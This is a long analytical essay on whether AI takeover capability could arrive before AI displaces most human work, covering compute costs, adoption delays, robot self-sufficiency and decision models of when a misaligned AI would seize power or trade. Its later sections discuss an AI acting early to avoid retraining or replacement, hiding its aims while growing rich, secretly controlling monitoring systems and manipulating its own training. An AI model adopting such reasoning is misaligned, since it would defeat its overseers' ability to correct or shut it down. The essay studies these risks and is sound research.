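Cheap AI matters much more if a takeover depends on having many AI copies, as in Karnofsky's account. Running ten million copies at $10,000 an hour each would cost $100 billion an hour, which would use up a year's world output in about seven weeks. Even at $50 an hour each, running them nonstop would cost more than $4 trillion a year. Anthropic's current spending on computing, nearly $40 billion a year, could keep that many copies running only if each cost less than 50 cents an hour. The largest forecasts of AI numbers also depend on low prices. The figure of nearly 2 billion agents depends on their running on cheap models, as Elliot Stewart notes in the October 8, 2026, issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

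An AI might avoid paying for its copies by stealing computing power, but expensive copies usually need a lot of hardware each, so a stolen data center could run only a few. Employers might instead pay to run the copies as workers, but AI would first have to pass wage parity in enough jobs to employ millions of them, which would shorten T-cap's lead over D-cap. T-cap could still have some lead, because a few well-paid occupations such as programming might employ enough copies long before AI could do most of the world's work.

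The first very capable AI might also be used to make AI cheaper. For a company that spends $40 billion a year on computing, a 10% gain in efficiency is worth $4 billion, enough to pay for 400,000 hours of the AI's work at $10,000 an hour. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to use an expensive system for this first. If it succeeded, prices could fall faster than they have so far, and both wage parity and a takeover by large numbers of AIs could come sooner.

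Cost is therefore a reason to expect takeover capability first only if a few very capable systems could take over without millions of helpers. If one of them cost $10,000 an hour and only price kept such AI out of $50-an-hour jobs, takeover capability would come about two years before the price fell to $50 at Roodman and Bye's rate of decline, or ten years before at Zhu's. I find the shorter lead more plausible because employers can switch models and the developer would have a strong reason to cut costs.

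## The delay between what AI can do and what it is used for

Price is only one reason employers may be slow to replace people with AI. They also have to find suitable products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, so even cheap and capable AI could take years to spread. During those years most people would still have their jobs, but AI might already be able to seize power.

Suppose AI becomes able to do most paid work in year 0 and able to take over in year 1. Suppose also that employers have replaced most workers by year 8. A takeover attempt at any time between years 1 and 8 would come before most workers had been replaced. The table varies the adoption gap and leaves everything else the same.

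| Adoption gap | Time in which a takeover would come first | If AI waits 3 years before acting | If AI waits 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | Displacement comes first | Displacement comes first |
| 2 years | 1 year | Displacement comes first | Displacement comes first |
| 8 years | 7 years | Takeover comes first | Displacement comes first |
| 30 years | 29 years | Takeover comes first | Takeover comes first |

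With a gap of six months, preemption is impossible, because AI has replaced most workers before it could take over.

A longer delay between what AI can do and what it is used for doesn't by itself make a takeover more likely. Suppose AI tries to seize power four years after it becomes able to do most human work, however quickly employers adopt it. AI will already be doing most of the world's work by then if adoption takes two years, but people will still be doing nearly all of it if adoption takes thirty. Slow adoption protects people from a takeover only if it postpones the date at which AI could succeed or gives them time to prepare.

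### How quickly employers are adopting AI

Nobody can yet measure how long employers would take to start using AI that can do most paid work, because no such AI exists. The closest evidence is how quickly they start using the abilities AI already has.

Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. According to older figures in Narayanan's presentation of *AI as Normal Technology*, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5–3.5% of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In an American survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. All these figures have probably risen since.

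By late 2026 there were signs that AI was affecting jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

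AI is only a possible cause of the shortfall, and higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic may explain part of it. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% lower than usual, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed, which suggests that AI played some part. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found no detectable effect on employment through 2025 in the occupations that used Anthropic's Claude most. It found slower real wage growth instead, mainly among low-paid workers.

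Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it had reduced white-collar jobs by about 4.5% in the four years since ChatGPT came out. At that rate, replacing half of them would take more than 40 years. The rate should rise as AI improves, but forecasts differ widely on how much. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6 to 16 million Americans may have to change jobs, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labor. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the workforce. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes a much faster change, based on scenarios from Anthropic. If one in five white-collar jobs disappeared in four years, half would be gone in ten years at the same rate.

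Even determined employers would take years to replace their workers with AI if they only stopped hiring. If a tenth of an occupation's workers leave each year and nobody replaces them, the occupation takes about six and a half years to shrink by half. An adoption gap of eight years is therefore roughly what to expect if employers nearly stopped hiring but laid nobody off.

### Why adoption could take decades

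*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts a longer delay. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that AI's economic and social effects will take decades. The essay distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and their adoption, each of which happens at its own pace. A hospital doesn't benefit from a better model until somebody has turned it into a product, the staff have learned when to trust it, and the hospital has changed its procedures. Some changes also require many organizations to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernize it.

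Earlier technologies spread slowly. According to an article from the IMF (2025), steam power brought large gains only after 1830, partly because firms had to move their workers into factories to benefit from it. In American manufacturing, the gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND.

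Sarma and colleagues add that AI may be different, since software reaches its users almost instantly and a sufficiently capable AI might help organizations adopt it, for example by rewriting a company's old programs, training its staff and drafting its application to the regulator. The regulator would still have to approve the application, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside obstacles like this to remain however good AI becomes. A sudden leap in AI's abilities would therefore not refute their view, but they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

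In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. The 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than any delay in adoption. Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including economic deployment, but respondents were asked to judge whether automation would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

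### Tasks that hold back the rest

Even widespread automation may change the economy slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, treat every task as a "weak link", because doing more of one task is of little use without more of the others. If AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts, total output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Here *s* is the share of GDP that those tasks account for today, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. They assume that work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of that work would raise output by less than a fifth, and unlimited amounts of 95% of all tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6. These results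 depend heavily on σ: if it were 0.75, unlimited remote work would more than triple output.

Weak links also help explain why people still have jobs. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, but labor's share of income fell only from 65% to 58%. People moved to tasks that machines couldn't do as cheaply. The task estimates are rough because they come from asking ChatGPT.

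None of this is evidence for a long adoption gap, because firms in the model automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply. Change is slow because machines take a long time to master the last tasks, so the ability to displace most human labor itself arrives late. The same arithmetic would apply, however, to tasks that machines could do but that law or habit reserved for people.

The model suggests that economic output would give little warning of a takeover. AI could do all remote work, perhaps including everything a takeover needs, before output had risen by a fifth. In a simulation where automation continues much as it has since 1950, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its present trend. But in another, where machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030, which people would notice.

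### Inside the companies that make AI

The adoption delay may give little protection against a takeover because it is shortest inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues point out that a new ability probably exists first inside the company that developed it. That company can immediately use it in its own research. Most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are much weaker there than in a hospital, for example.

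| Obstacle | A hospital | A company that makes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a usable product | Waits for a supplier to build one | Can use the model directly |
| Learning to use it | Busy staff learn when they can | Staff include the people who built it |
| Reorganizing the work | Several professions have to agree | Managers can redesign research around it |
| Law and liability | Malpractice law and rules for medical devices | Few outside rules on internal use |

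Adoption has been fast at some of these companies, where AI already writes most new code. In the eight-year example, an AI company might finish adopting the new AI within months of year 0. If the research feedback loop were strong, the company's next systems could be superhuman by year 1. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find fast progress inside a company especially worrying when adoption outside it is slow, because outsiders would see little until the company released something.

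Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would become superintelligent, because better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying it. Some of those obstacles apply to AI companies, which need chips and electricity for experiments. But a company doesn't need a hospital regulator's approval to let AI design the next AI. Slow adoption by hospitals is therefore weak evidence that AI research will also be slow.

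In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that their argument about jobs doesn't cover misuse, since an attacker can do harm without first reorganizing a company. They mean people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an AI that acts for itself. Their confidence about safety rests on a separate view that people can keep AI under control without solving alignment. They acknowledge that one can accept their view of the economy while rejecting their view of safety.

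### What slow adoption keeps from AI

On the other hand, an AI that few organizations use has fewer ways to seize power. It can't quietly redirect payments from accounts it isn't allowed to manage, command soldiers who take orders only from people, or hijack robots that haven't been built. People could also switch it off with little disruption.

Slow adoption also leaves time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, they suggest using AI to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully. They see a precedent in automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and could make better use of the tools.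 By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period in the internet's early years when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

People might not use the time that slow adoption gives them to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. Slow adoption can also delay AI-based defenses. For example, a hospital that takes eight years to trust AI with its patient records may take just as long to trust it to protect its network.

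### Which takeovers the delay would postpone

A takeover through control of institutions depends on adoption. In the earlier example of a government that dismissed most of its officials, the AI succeeded in the tenth year but would probably have failed in the first. If AI could seize power this way once employers and governments were halfway through the adoption gap, it could do so in year 4 of an eight-year gap or year 15 of a thirty-year gap. Slower adoption would therefore give people eleven more years before AI could take over. It would also lengthen the period in which a takeover would come before displacement, from four years to fifteen, because it would delay displacement by twenty-two years.

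How quickly the average employer adopts AI may be a poor guide to this delay, because a few institutions hold most of the power an AI would want. A government that fears a rival might rush AI into its army and intelligence services while its courts and hospitals adopted it more slowly. The expensive AI political adviser that Kokotajlo describes needs only one faction to listen to it. If the army adopted AI in three years and everyone else took thirty, people would have much less time than the average suggested.

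Slow adoption does much less to postpone a takeover by hacking and research. AI can develop the necessary skills inside one company, so it could become capable of takeover in year 1 whether other employers needed two years or thirty to adopt it. Banks, power grids and armies already depend on networked computers, which an intruder can attack whether or not their owners use AI. Biological weapons are harder because, as Kapoor and Narayanan note, an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical know-how. But these obstacles would remain even if every office adopted AI tomorrow. Slow adoption helps against this kind of takeover mainly because people have fewer automated machines to lose control of and can still do without AI. An AI that seized control in year 1 would also need human workers to keep its power stations and chip factories running.

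## Whether a takeover needs an economy that runs without people

Some critics of takeover scenarios argue that AI could not safely attack people until machines could run power stations, mines and chip factories without them. If they are right, takeover capability has to wait for physical automation, so T-cap loses most of the lead over D-cap that hacking and office skills might have given it.

Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replies that an AI that did this would probably doom itself too. Power stations have countless parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. AI chips last about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated ever created. Only a few companies, spread around the world, handle each step, and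 much of what their engineers know isn't written down.

An AI might work out how to do these jobs by itself, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. AI Impacts thinks it would have to practice first, and that people would more easily notice an AI making chips than one lying about its aims. This assumes the practice would look suspicious, but chipmakers and power companies would probably pay for AI that could run their plants, so it could learn the work openly, as a product.

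The objection also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive. An AI that didn't care about surviving might kill everyone anyway, though it would have less reason to seek power.

### When machines could keep themselves going

AI would stop depending on people once it became self-sufficient. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using robots to run the mines, power stations and chip factories. In terms of her three milestones, AI production would then have reached adequacy.

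Self-sufficiency requires that the robots already exist or that the AIs can build them in time, whereas displacement capability (D-cap) depends only on what AI could do and at what price. Self-sufficiency doesn't require machines that can wait tables or cut hair, but it does require machines to do every job in the industries that support the AI. It could therefore arrive before or after D-cap.

Cotra thought in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never arrive.

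Lee and Cotra disagree first about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Lee points to their hands, since a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. Cotra suspects that the bigger problem is the AI controlling the robots, and that existing robots would become useful with better AI. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) offers some support for her view. Human operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Even Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

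He worries at least as much about repairs. A human body can work for decades with the right inputs, but ten million robots that each broke down once a week would need 520 million repairs a year, and something would have to do them.

Lee also thinks machines spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's sidewalk food delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, which Lee blames on some mix of reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot as capable as a person, he expects that producing 100 million to a billion of them will take 10 to 20 years.

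Cotra prefers to extrapolate from a trend. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made 10 million in about ten years and 100 million less than four years after that. Needing ten times as many robots would therefore add only a few years. The forecast depends more on whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend, and the two disagree about that.

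Binder expects much faster growth once AI can do people's cognitive work. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor would pay for itself in six weeks. In his model, which uses American data on what each industry buys from the others, robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years, although electricity generation takes about four years to double. Starship's history may be a poor guide to how fast robots would spread through chip factories, because lunch delivery is a far less profitable business.

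But self-sufficiency also requires machines to do obscure and unprofitable jobs, such as climbing telephone poles and threading cables through crawl spaces. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs. Lee expects specialized machines to do 95–99% of the work, with people doing the rest. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. An economy could therefore become enormous and heavily armed while still depending on human workers, who could stop it by striking.

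Chip factories are the hardest case. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on such knowledge, since a chip shortage is holding them back and automation would increase production. She also expects AI to become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

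Her forecast depends heavily on this last ability. An AI that learned unfamiliar jobs quickly could cope with gaps anywhere in the supply chain, while one that needed special training for each job would have to wait until somebody had automated all of them. Cotra acknowledges that current agents lag behind people at learning on the job. She also says a superintelligent system might do without most robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that could take decades too.

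### Three outcomes with different needs

The objection is strongest against an AI that kills everyone at once. A takeover could also end in other ways, which require less of the AI.

| Outcome | What the AI needs | Self-sufficient AI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and survives | Machines that can do every job that keeps it running | Required |
| AI rules over people who keep working | Enough workers who obey, and a way to deal with those who refuse | Not required |
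| People can't regain control | People who keep supplying it, knowingly or not, and are unable to stop it | Not required |

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND notes that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To cause extinction, an AI would have to keep acting against the survivors after society had begun to collapse, so his team lists the ability to operate without human support as one of four requirements. The AI would also need to have extinction as its aim, control the necessary physical systems, and be able both to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing.

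The Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI would not need to hurry once people had lost control. It could take over with human help, replace its helpers with robots over many years and then kill everyone. It might also never kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, and suggests that sparing people might help the AI keep human allies during a transition. AI may therefore need to be self-sufficient before it causes extinction, even if it can take over earlier.

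The last outcome in the table may have the least need for an economy that runs without people. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a podcast interview, Shulman argues that people could lose the decisive contest early, when AI secretly gains control of the computers they use to train and monitor it. They would keep receiving good news and would go on building chip factories, power stations and robots. The AI would depend on them completely, but they would supply everything it needed without knowing they had lost control.

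This works only while people don't find out, or if they find out too late to destroy the AI's data centers. Shulman calls the AI's dependence on supply chains a relative weakness early on, but thinks the main benefit of that dependence is that it gives governments a chance to regulate AI beforehand. An AI without machines of its own would have to stay hidden, or be able to threaten enough harm to make governments hesitate to attack it.

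### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Cotra suggested a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which a thousand people without special skills wear cameras and earpieces and follow AI instructions to do the physical jobs that robots can't. In a conversation with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described a similar step toward a robot economy, in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone.

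Lee agrees that such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But he rejects Cotra's figure for how many people it would need. She thinks millions of robots might do nearly all the work, leaving only thousands of jobs for people, though she guesses that AI today needs tens of millions of people. Lee argues that if a mine in Chile produces something the AI needs, somebody has to be at that mine, and the same is true of thousands of other places. He first guessed that tens of millions of people would be necessary, but later said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

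An AI could bribe or threaten a thousand people one at a time, and Cotra notes that at this scale a few willing defectors would become a serious concern. If it needed tens of millions, it couldn't recruit them secretly and would have to keep a large part of the existing economy going, including employers, shops and police. To do that, it would need to control governments or leave people unaware that anything had changed.

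The earpieces would also weaken the workers' position. A chip engineer who refuses to work is hard to replace because few others know the job. If AI learned what the engineers know, anyone with working hands could take the engineer's place. Strikes could then become much less of a threat, even before robots had good hands.

### Whether AI could rule through people

An AI would need human allies to rule in this way, and Shulman thinks human factions pursuing their own interests might do much of the subjugating themselves. The allies might not benefit for long. The Spanish, for example, gradually subjugated the local peoples who had helped them overthrow the Aztecs. AI could make its allies' weapons more accurate and their military intelligence better, so it would need fewer allies.

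Even a small group can sometimes take a country. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain to Daniel Filan (2025) how this happens. Soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so coup leaders try to convince each unit that all the others have already joined. They seize the radio stations, announce that they have won, and count on nobody daring to disagree. A tenth of the army can succeed even if most of the rest prefers the old government, because the soldiers who prefer it don't know that their comrades do too. Davidson was describing human plotters, but an AI that controlled communications could similarly convince workers that everyone else had already joined.

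Keeping power is harder than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually returned the country to more democratic rule because so many parts of society were unhappy and stopped cooperating. An AI that depended on human workers would have the same weakness. If people obeyed it because they expected everyone else to, their obedience could collapse quickly after one visible and successful refusal.

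Shulman expects surveillance to keep human workers from resisting. Billions of smartphones already have cameras and microphones, and an AI with enough cheap labor could watch everyone and stop a revolt before it spread. But it is easier to spot people organizing a strike than deliberately working badly. If only the engineers understand a machine, the AI can't easily tell sabotage from an honest mistake.

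Some strikes would also hurt the AI sooner than others. Power station workers could soon stop most data centers, but their own families would lose heat, water and hospitals, and more people understand their jobs than understand chipmaking. Chip factory workers have the knowledge that is hardest to replace, but if they stopped work, the AI could run for years on the chips it had.

An AI could reduce its need for human cooperation by waiting until governments had automated their armies for their own reasons. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that replacing officials and soldiers with AI removes people who might refuse or delay orders. A misaligned AI in control of an automated army would not have to persuade soldiers, though it would still have to get chips made.

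How long this rule would have to last depends on how soon robots could replace human labor. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggested that AI better than the best human experts at all remote work could use people's physical labor to build robots, and might no longer need that labor within one or two years. On Lee's view, people would have to keep obeying for a decade or more. Many unpopular governments survive for two years, but it would be much harder to keep workers obedient for ten while they build their own replacements, although each new robot would make the next refusal less effective.

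### How much later takeover would become possible

To have takeover capability, an AI needs only lasting control, which it could have while people still did the physical work. A stricter definition, being able to kill everyone at once and survive, would require self-sufficient AI. That would put T-cap at around 2036 by Cotra's estimate or 2076 by Lee's median.

If an AI rules through people, T-cap could come a year or two before self-sufficiency if Cotra is right about robots, or at least a decade before if Lee is right. Lee's slower forecast makes the early period riskier for the AI, but it also lengthens the time in which most people would still be working if a takeover happened. If people have already lost the ability to stop an AI and keep supplying it without realizing it, the objection hardly changes the date of T-cap.

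The objection does make politics and concealment more important, because an AI without robots has to keep millions of people cooperating or unaware for years.

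## Whether a misaligned AI would rather grow rich than seize power

An AI that could seize power might expect to do better by earning money than by taking over, because employers and customers would cooperate willingly and it wouldn't have to keep millions of human workers obedient. How long it waited would matter a great deal, because a takeover preempts displacement only if it happens while most people still have their jobs.

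The simplest model compares a gamble with a safe gain. If failure is worth nothing to the AI, it attempts a takeover when

chance of success × value of everything > value of the share it could gain peacefully.

Suppose a misaligned AI could peacefully gain a tenth of the world's resources, or try to seize all of them with a 30% chance of success and end up with nothing if it fails. A risk-neutral AI, which values resources in proportion to their amount, would try to seize them, because the attempt is worth 0.30 to it and peace 0.10. A risk-averse AI that values the square root of the amount would keep the peace, because peace is worth about 0.32 to it and the attempt is still worth 0.30. To a risk-averse AI, each additional unit of resources matters less than the one before, so a modest gain it can count on may be worth more than a small chance of everything.

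| Share the AI could gain peacefully | A risk-neutral AI attacks if its chance of success exceeds | An AI that values the square root attacks if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| One millionth | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Mild risk aversion does little to deter an AI from trying to seize power if it could get only a tiny share of resources peacefully. AI systems today can't own anything, and the company that made one can delete it at any time. The share it could get peacefully is therefore close to zero unless its owners happen to want what it wants.

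### Whether the AI could afford to wait

An AI with a poor chance of seizing power could wait for a better one. Suppose that waiting a year would raise its chance of success from 30% to 60%, but that its developers might retrain or replace it in the meantime. Waiting would improve its overall chance only if the risk of being retrained or replaced were below 50%, because at 50% its overall chance would still be 30%.

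*Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that the risk of being changed or replaced could be high enough to force an AI to attempt a takeover early. Training might change its aims by accident. Its developers might try a new alignment method, or drop the model because a competitor's is better or the board has fired the chief executive. A successor with a different strange goal would be a disaster for an AI with a strange goal of its own, even if people don't care which of the two they get. The first AI to attempt a takeover might therefore be fairly weak, and still worse than people at many mental tasks. People would have a better chance of defeating it, and plans that would be useless against a superintelligent system might work.

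The next table extends the example over several years. It shows the chance that the AI survives until a given year and then succeeds, for three levels of yearly risk that people retrain or replace it.

| When it acts | Chance of success if it acts | Yearly risk 5% | Yearly risk 20% | Yearly risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After 1 year | 60% | 57% | 48% | 30% |
| After 2 years | 80% | 72% | 51% | 20% |
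| After 3 years | 90% | 77% | 46% | 11% |
| After 4 years | 95% | 77% | 39% | 6% |

At a yearly risk of 20%, the AI does best to act after two years, when it would have an 80% chance of success. At 5%, it does best to wait three or four years. Above 50%, it does best to act immediately, though it would probably fail. Such an attempt would come before T-cap and so wouldn't count as T-act, but it might alarm people enough to delay both.

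The AI can wait longer if its successor would want similar things. Suppose its developers are certain to retrain it within the year, but it would consider the retrained version's victory 60% as good as its own. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which is still more than 0.30. A capable AI might also learn to manipulate its own training so that its aims survived. But it might become able to attempt a takeover before it learned to do that, and then it would still have reason to act soon.

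These calculations assume that the AI reasons well about its own future. One reader of the essay doubted this, because developers don't select AI systems for how sensibly they treat their future selves. Some systems might therefore attack too early and others wait too long. Another reader expected any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success to be quite rational overall.

A third reader objected that the AI would have options besides attacking and waiting. It could trade, persuade people to give it legal rights, or argue openly for its values in writings that would survive if its developers deleted the AI. The essay's author agreed that takeover looks much less attractive to an AI whose attempt would probably fail.

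Trading doesn't rule out a later attack, however, because wealth can make a coup more likely to succeed. An AI with money can buy computing power, pay human allies, and become the supplier that an army or a power grid relies on. Suppose that five years of honest business raise its peaceful share from 10% to 40%, and its chance of a successful takeover from 30% to 90%. Even the AI that values the square root of its resources would then attack, despite having much more to lose, because the square root of 40% is about 0.63 and the attempt is worth 0.90. It would not have attacked at the start, when peace was worth about 0.32 and an attempt 0.30. Until the attack, it would have behaved just like an AI that never meant to attack.

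### Trade against theft

Katja Grace argues that takeover is a poor plan for most AIs with unusual values. People's tastes change all the time, and an AI that talks to billions of them could promote its values by writing, making videos or treating its preferences as normal in conversation. She thinks this is more promising, for an AI that is cleverer than a person but can't conquer the world, than hiding its aims and betting on total victory later. Gaining influence over 1% of the world might win it about 1% of the future. AIs that did this would also be much easier to notice than AIs that hid.

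In the online discussion that followed, Matthew Barnett pointed out that people "take over" small parts of the world every day by earning income and buying property. More skilled people usually earn more, and he saw no evidence that force becomes more profitable than trade above some level of skill. The rest of the world could easily seize everything a small town owns, but the loot wouldn't be worth the effort of organizing and fighting. Similarly, AIs might acquire 99.999% of all wealth through trade and have little reason to steal the rest. Barnett accepted that an AI would probably attack if a takeover required almost no resources and trade required some. He doubted this would happen soon because he expected any superintelligent AI to have powerful AI rivals.

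Several people replied that an AI could attack to remove a danger, even if the last 0.001% of property was worthless to it. Humans who kept that property would still be rivals with different aims. They might own more than the AI had estimated, or use it unexpectedly well to win back much more, perhaps by building another AI.

Another reply was that an AI might want the planet people live on, not just the property they own. It might turn the Earth's matter into computers by a process that killed people as a side effect. Barnett answered that people would need only enough wealth to pay for a habitable place to live, which could be a tiny share of a very rich economy. He also thought that dismantling the Earth would come only after so much economic development that the world would already have changed beyond recognition.

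Others thought the AIs wouldn't have time to grow rich. One person, who expected superintelligence by about 2027, doubted that AIs would spend long enough being influential but too weak to take over. Developers would also retrain any AI that openly promoted aims they disliked. The remaining misaligned AIs would mostly be those with almost no power and those that stayed hidden until they had a great deal.

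The history of war gives some support to both sides. Over three centuries, investment in infrastructure such as roads may have raised output per person in the Roman Empire by about 25%, while conquest increased the empire's population from around 5 million to more than 60 million. War was very profitable when land was the main source of wealth. After industrialization it brought poor returns, because armies destroyed the factories and killed the skilled workers that made a country valuable. AI could make war profitable again if it could quickly rebuild what it had destroyed and copy its best workers.

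Barnett's argument is most convincing about an AI that has only just become able to take over, because it would lose a lot in a fight and might fail. As AI becomes stronger, it would lose less by using force, and people would become less useful as trading partners. Even if he is right about every stage, the gradual route could end with people holding a hundred-thousandth of the world's wealth without anyone having attacked them.

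### What the formal models assume

Several authors have turned arguments like these into mathematical models. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc and threaten to punish theft, but the AI would give up less by stealing it than by buying it if they didn't follow through. If people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it, the AI expects them to carry out the threat, so it buys the zinc.

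Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish. If several such AIs control different territories and people can move between them, each AI takes only part of the zinc so that people will stay. If people can't leave, a single dominant AI taxes them moderately so that they will keep producing. In both cases the AI restrains itself only if

patience × (theft now − theft later) ≥ theft now − moderate taking.

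Here "theft now" is what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, and "theft later" is what it gets each year afterward. "Moderate taking" is what it gets every year by taking less. Patience is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the AI values next year's income compared with this year's. Suppose that theft yields 100 tons of zinc in the first year but only 10 a year afterward, because people see little point in working, while moderate taking, in the form of a tax, yields 40 tons every year. The AI prefers the tax if its patience is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be very patient.

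Even an AI with only one opportunity to steal might pay people instead. People could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, so the AI would have to pay in advance to get more. The worst outcome therefore requires that people can't credibly punish the AI, that they can't escape it, and that it cares little about the future. Thompson warns that trying to build AI with only short-term aims could backfire, because a powerful AI with such aims would immediately take as much as it could.

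This depends on the AI still wanting what people produce. Thompson argues that it would, because it would have better uses for its time than making zinc. But suppose the AI could replace people with machines that produced 50 tons a year on the same land. Theft would then yield 100 tons in the first year and 50 in every later year. That is more than the tax would yield in any year, so the AI would gain more by stealing however patient it was. Thompson suggests that people might pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it did to them, but they would still need to have something it wanted.

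Thompson's results are also less relevant to takeover than they seem. In the model, an AI that people can punish chooses between trade and force, but a dominant AI never trades and has already taken over by the time it sets taxes. Thompson calls the dominant AI a "rational autocrat" and accepts that it might keep people as slaves, though it would have reason to keep them healthy. The model explains why life under such an AI might be bearable, but it includes no reason for the AI to leave people in charge.

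*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov 2026) studies the decision to seize control more directly. In its model, an AI earns one unit of reward each period, and people may shut it down at any time. It can remove that danger forever by taking control, but doing so involves a one-time loss of reward. If the AI values each period 99% as much as the one before and the risk of shutdown is 1% per period, cooperation is worth about 50 units to it, and control is worth 99 units minus the loss. It therefore takes control unless the loss is more than about 49 units. A less patient AI that values each period 90% as much as the one before, and faces a 10% risk of shutdown per period, takes control only if the loss is below about 3.7 units.

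People can work this out too. If they know that the AI would lose nothing by fighting, their best option is to shut it down first, so no peaceful arrangement is stable. Peace can last if the AI would lose by fighting and people know it. Saklakov adds that people may be unable to check this, because calculating what a complex AI would do in every situation is too hard. They could then attack even a peaceful AI.

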